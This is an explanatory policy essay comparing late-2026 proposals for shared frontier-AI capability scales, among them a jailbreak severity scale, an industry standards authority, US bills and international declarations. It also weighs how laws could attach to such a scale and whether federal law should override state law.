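The Frontier Model Forum proposed a shared severity scale in November 2026, but it grades jailbreaks rather than models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broadly it works and how easily people can use it.

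This scale may lead the companies toward a common measure of capability, though it can't place a model in a tier. Suppose the same jailbreak works on Larch's model and Alder's. To judge how much capability it unlocks in each, a grader has to know what the model can do without safeguards, which is also what a capability tier describes.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan to create a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

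*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest description of the Authority's planned work. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. It would also set the benchmarks that decide which models need an assessment, which would amount to a common threshold. The planners had not agreed whether the Authority would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs some tests, but several planners doubted it had the resources to do enough.

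The companies modeled the Authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels may have to close. No law requires an AI developer to join the Authority, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. If Alder refused to lower its threshold from thirty points to fifteen, the Authority could criticize or expel Alder, but Alder could keep selling its model.

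The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The planners expect to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first assessments but could add them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry reasonably worry that the Authority could shut competitors out, especially open-weight developers with no say in the standards. The Authority could reduce this concern by publishing its tests for anyone to run, though it might have to keep some tasks secret to stop developers from training on them.

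On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. None of the layers includes a capability threshold.

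The accord creates no legal duties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and those meetings would include Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, which are not among the companies planning the Authority.

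### What the US government could do

The federal government already judges some models, but outsiders can't see how. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." Executive Order 14409 also created a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the assessment. But companies can't plan for a secret threshold, and states and foreign governments can't refer to one in their laws.

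The clearest proposal for public tiers is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a document from November that names no author. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check that the safeguards matched the risk.

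The proposal is based on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Nuclear categories apply to facilities, and biosafety levels specify how laboratories should handle dangerous organisms. In both cases, an inspector can visit the site where the dangerous material is kept. Inspection also works for an AI model on its developer's servers, but it works less well once the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run a copy.

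Six months is also very little time. The agencies could start with the UK institute's simulated network for testing cyberattacks, but they would have no suitable test for biological weapons. They could meet the deadline by publishing written descriptions and adding tests later. Until then, examiners at two companies might interpret the same description differently, much as the companies do now.

The plan is weaker on enforcement because it describes penalties for hiding or ignoring serious risks only in its section on military AI. A company that sold a chatbot to the public might therefore face no clear penalty for rejecting the advice of the examiner in its offices.

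In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents it as six principles to guide legislation and executive action. Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory tests of four risks is narrower.

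Three bills would give the government more direct power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4. The table compares them with the unsigned framework.

| Proposal | What it adds | Does it set tiers? | Stronger state laws |
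|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | No binding ones | Remain |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Approval would need some threshold | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Limits would need some measure of capability | Remain |
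| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Hazard levels, and federal examiners inside companies | Yes, with safeguards for each level | Not addressed |

A regulator that can block a model has to decide how much danger is too much. If it decided case by case, it could respond to dangers that nobody had foreseen, but Larch might spend a year training a model before learning that the model couldn't be sold. A published scale would let Larch estimate the regulator's decision in advance and budget for the safeguards. The regulator could keep a separate power to act on dangers the scale had missed, as long as it had to explain each use.

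### Standards committees and groups of countries

Technical standards could provide a common scale without a new regulator. The EU AI Act relies on European standards bodies to turn its legal requirements into detailed instructions. Those bodies have concentrated on high-risk uses such as hiring, and their slow progress helped delay the rules for those uses. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how often managers review them, but it sets no capability thresholds.

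China updates its guidance faster. In September 2026, National Technical Committee 260, a standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years. It has one appendix on grading risks and another on managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A document is probably easier to revise every year when it is guidance and no penalties depend on its wording.

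Britain, by contrast, has a good test but little legal power to use it. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in AI safety policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and the second is the lack of statutory powers to access models. The UK institute can therefore run its simulated-network test on a new model only if the developer cooperates, and a developer that expected a bad result could refuse.

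International statements have become more specific. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called on September 22 for international oversight of frontier AI. On November 9, six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed a declaration in Paris. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

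If the signatories carry this out, people could compare Larch's test results with Alder's even if the two companies kept different thresholds. But the United States, Britain and China did not sign on November 9, and neither did several large developers.

| Company | White House accord | Planning the Standards Authority | Paris declaration, as of November 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
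| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, NVIDIA and xAI | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | No | No | Yes |

In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposed a larger role for governments. It argues that they should have to test the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by the developer and by independent assessors, and that countries should align their testing. Governments would build on industry's existing standards but keep authority over the requirements. This seems sensible, because developers know a lot about designing tests but have a commercial interest in where the cut-off falls.

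Microsoft proposes mandatory government testing only for "frontier-defining" models. A model could lose that status because others improved, even if it were no less dangerous than before. The same could happen under the EU's definition. A fixed capability threshold would keep such models in the testing program, but the number of models to test would grow every year.

The main routes divide the work as follows.

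| Route | Who writes the scale | Who tests models | Who enforces it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority, planned | A body that three developers would found | Outside testers, and perhaps the Authority | Undecided | The Authority revises its standards |
| White House accord | Each company | The company, with an outside auditor for its controls | Nobody | Companies meet regularly |
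| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Federal agencies and laboratories | Federal examiners | Federal government, with penalties described only for military AI | Not stated |
| European standards | European standards bodies | Mostly companies | Authorities under the AI Act | The standards bodies write a new edition and the European Commission accepts it |
| Paris declaration | Governments, researchers and companies together | Independent evaluators, among others | National authorities | Signatories update the standards as models improve |
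| China's Framework 3.0 | A national standards committee | Mostly companies | Nobody, for the framework itself | The committee has issued a new version each year since 2024 |

### How a law can attach to a shared scale

Suppose one of these bodies publishes a scale for cyberattacks. A model reaches Level 2 if it completes the attack on the UK institute's simulated network in at least two of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. A government wants Larch to vet its customers if Larch's chatbot reaches that level.

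The government could name the scale in its law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A single sentence could then require customer vetting for every Level 2 model, and legislators wouldn't have to design a hacking test. But they would have to choose which edition of the scale to use. If they chose the 2027 edition, nearly every new model might be in Level 2 by 2029, and the level would no longer identify the most dangerous ones.

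If the law automatically followed the newest edition, whoever wrote the scale could change companies' legal duties without the government's approval. If the planned Authority wrote it, three developers would help write rules for themselves and their rivals. One solution is to give a public agency 90 days to accept or reject each new edition, with the old one in force until then. The agency would need enough technical staff to assess each edition itself.

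Deemed compliance is more flexible. The law sets a general duty, such as keeping the risk of cyberattacks acceptable, and treats any company that follows the scale as having met it. Article 40 of the EU AI Act similarly presumes that a company following an accepted European standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Larch would have a predictable way to comply, and a company with a better method could still use it.

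A company can follow the scale and still cause harm. Suppose Larch's model succeeds once in ten attempts and stays in Level 1. An attacker then gives it a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and it breaks into a real waterworks. If following the scale protects Larch from lawsuits, the town pays for the damage and Larch has little reason to look for dangers outside the official test.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would prevent this by denying companies any immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability under state law for complying with federal rules. Compliance would still protect Larch from a regulator's fine, though Larch might argue that it would be worth very little without protection from state liability too. A court could separately consider whether the company had ignored a danger it knew about.

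Mutual recognition of test results would let one laboratory's work count in several countries. OECD members have done this for chemicals since 1981, accepting safety data from one another's laboratories if the tests followed agreed guidelines and laboratory practices.

The savings depend on the test. Fifty attempts at the simulated network, with 100 million tokens each, would use 5 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, this comes to

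50 × 100 × $10 = $50,000.

If five countries each ran the test, the four duplicate runs would cost $200,000 plus staff time, a small sum for a frontier developer. Trials with hundreds of volunteers are much slower and more expensive, so recognition would probably save more on biological weapons testing, once a suitable test exists.

But a mistake by the first laboratory would put the model in the wrong level in all five countries. Developers might also choose the laboratory whose tests drew out the least ability from their models. Countries could guard against both problems by accepting only results with published test settings and by repeating a random sample of tests, which would be cheap for the simulated network.

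A crosswalk table would require the fewest changes to existing rules. A law could state that a model in OpenAI's High tier or Anthropic's Tier 2 counts as Level 2. Governments could start using the table within weeks, and companies could keep their own frameworks. But the table would go out of date whenever a company revised a tier, and a company could escape a legal duty by redefining its own tier.

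A government could limit this risk by dating every entry, leaving blanks where tiers don't match and using the table only to decide which models to test first. The test results would then determine the legal duty. This would make the table less powerful, but an error in it would delay a test rather than directly exempt a dangerous model from safeguards.

### Should federal law replace state law?

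In the United States, a national scale could add to state laws or replace them. Suppose Congress required customer vetting at fifteen points of uplift and New York required it at ten. If the federal law allowed stricter state rules, New York could keep its threshold of ten. If it preempted, or overrode, state rules, the threshold would be fifteen everywhere.

There is a reasonable case for replacing state rules with federal ones. California, New York and Illinois now use the same compute and revenue thresholds, but another state could create its own capability tiers and tests. Larch would find it hard to release different versions of a chatbot in different states, so it might have to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. Federal agencies also have classified information about attackers that state officials usually lack.

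OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* suggests that states develop harmonized safety laws and that the federal government build on them with its own institutions. In a later proposal, OpenAI asks for public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments.

Timing is a major problem for any law that replaces state rules. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and warned that Congress could remove state laws long before a federal system was working. The framework depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not exist. It also left CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies that would be evaluated, which could let those companies influence how strict the tests were.

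Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the bill replaced state laws as soon as the president signed it, developers could spend those 18 months with neither set of rules in force. The bill avoids this gap by leaving stronger state laws in place. A bill that did replace state laws could avoid the gap by keeping them in force until the federal regulator had published its scale and begun testing models against it.

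Congress would also have to decide how strict the federal rules should be. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. New York's retreat from its ban on risky releases supports their concern.

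ARI's separate paper on federal governance leaves some room for federal law to replace state law on cybersecurity, loss of control, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Those are the three areas a common risk scale would most likely cover. ARI would protect the states' power to legislate outside them, and wants states to keep full authority within them until Congress enacts and implements a strong framework. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how strong the federal system must be before it replaces state law, and who decides that it is ready.

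At the end of September, Duball described Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. Unless that changes, most capability thresholds with legal force in the United States will be those developers set in their own frameworks.
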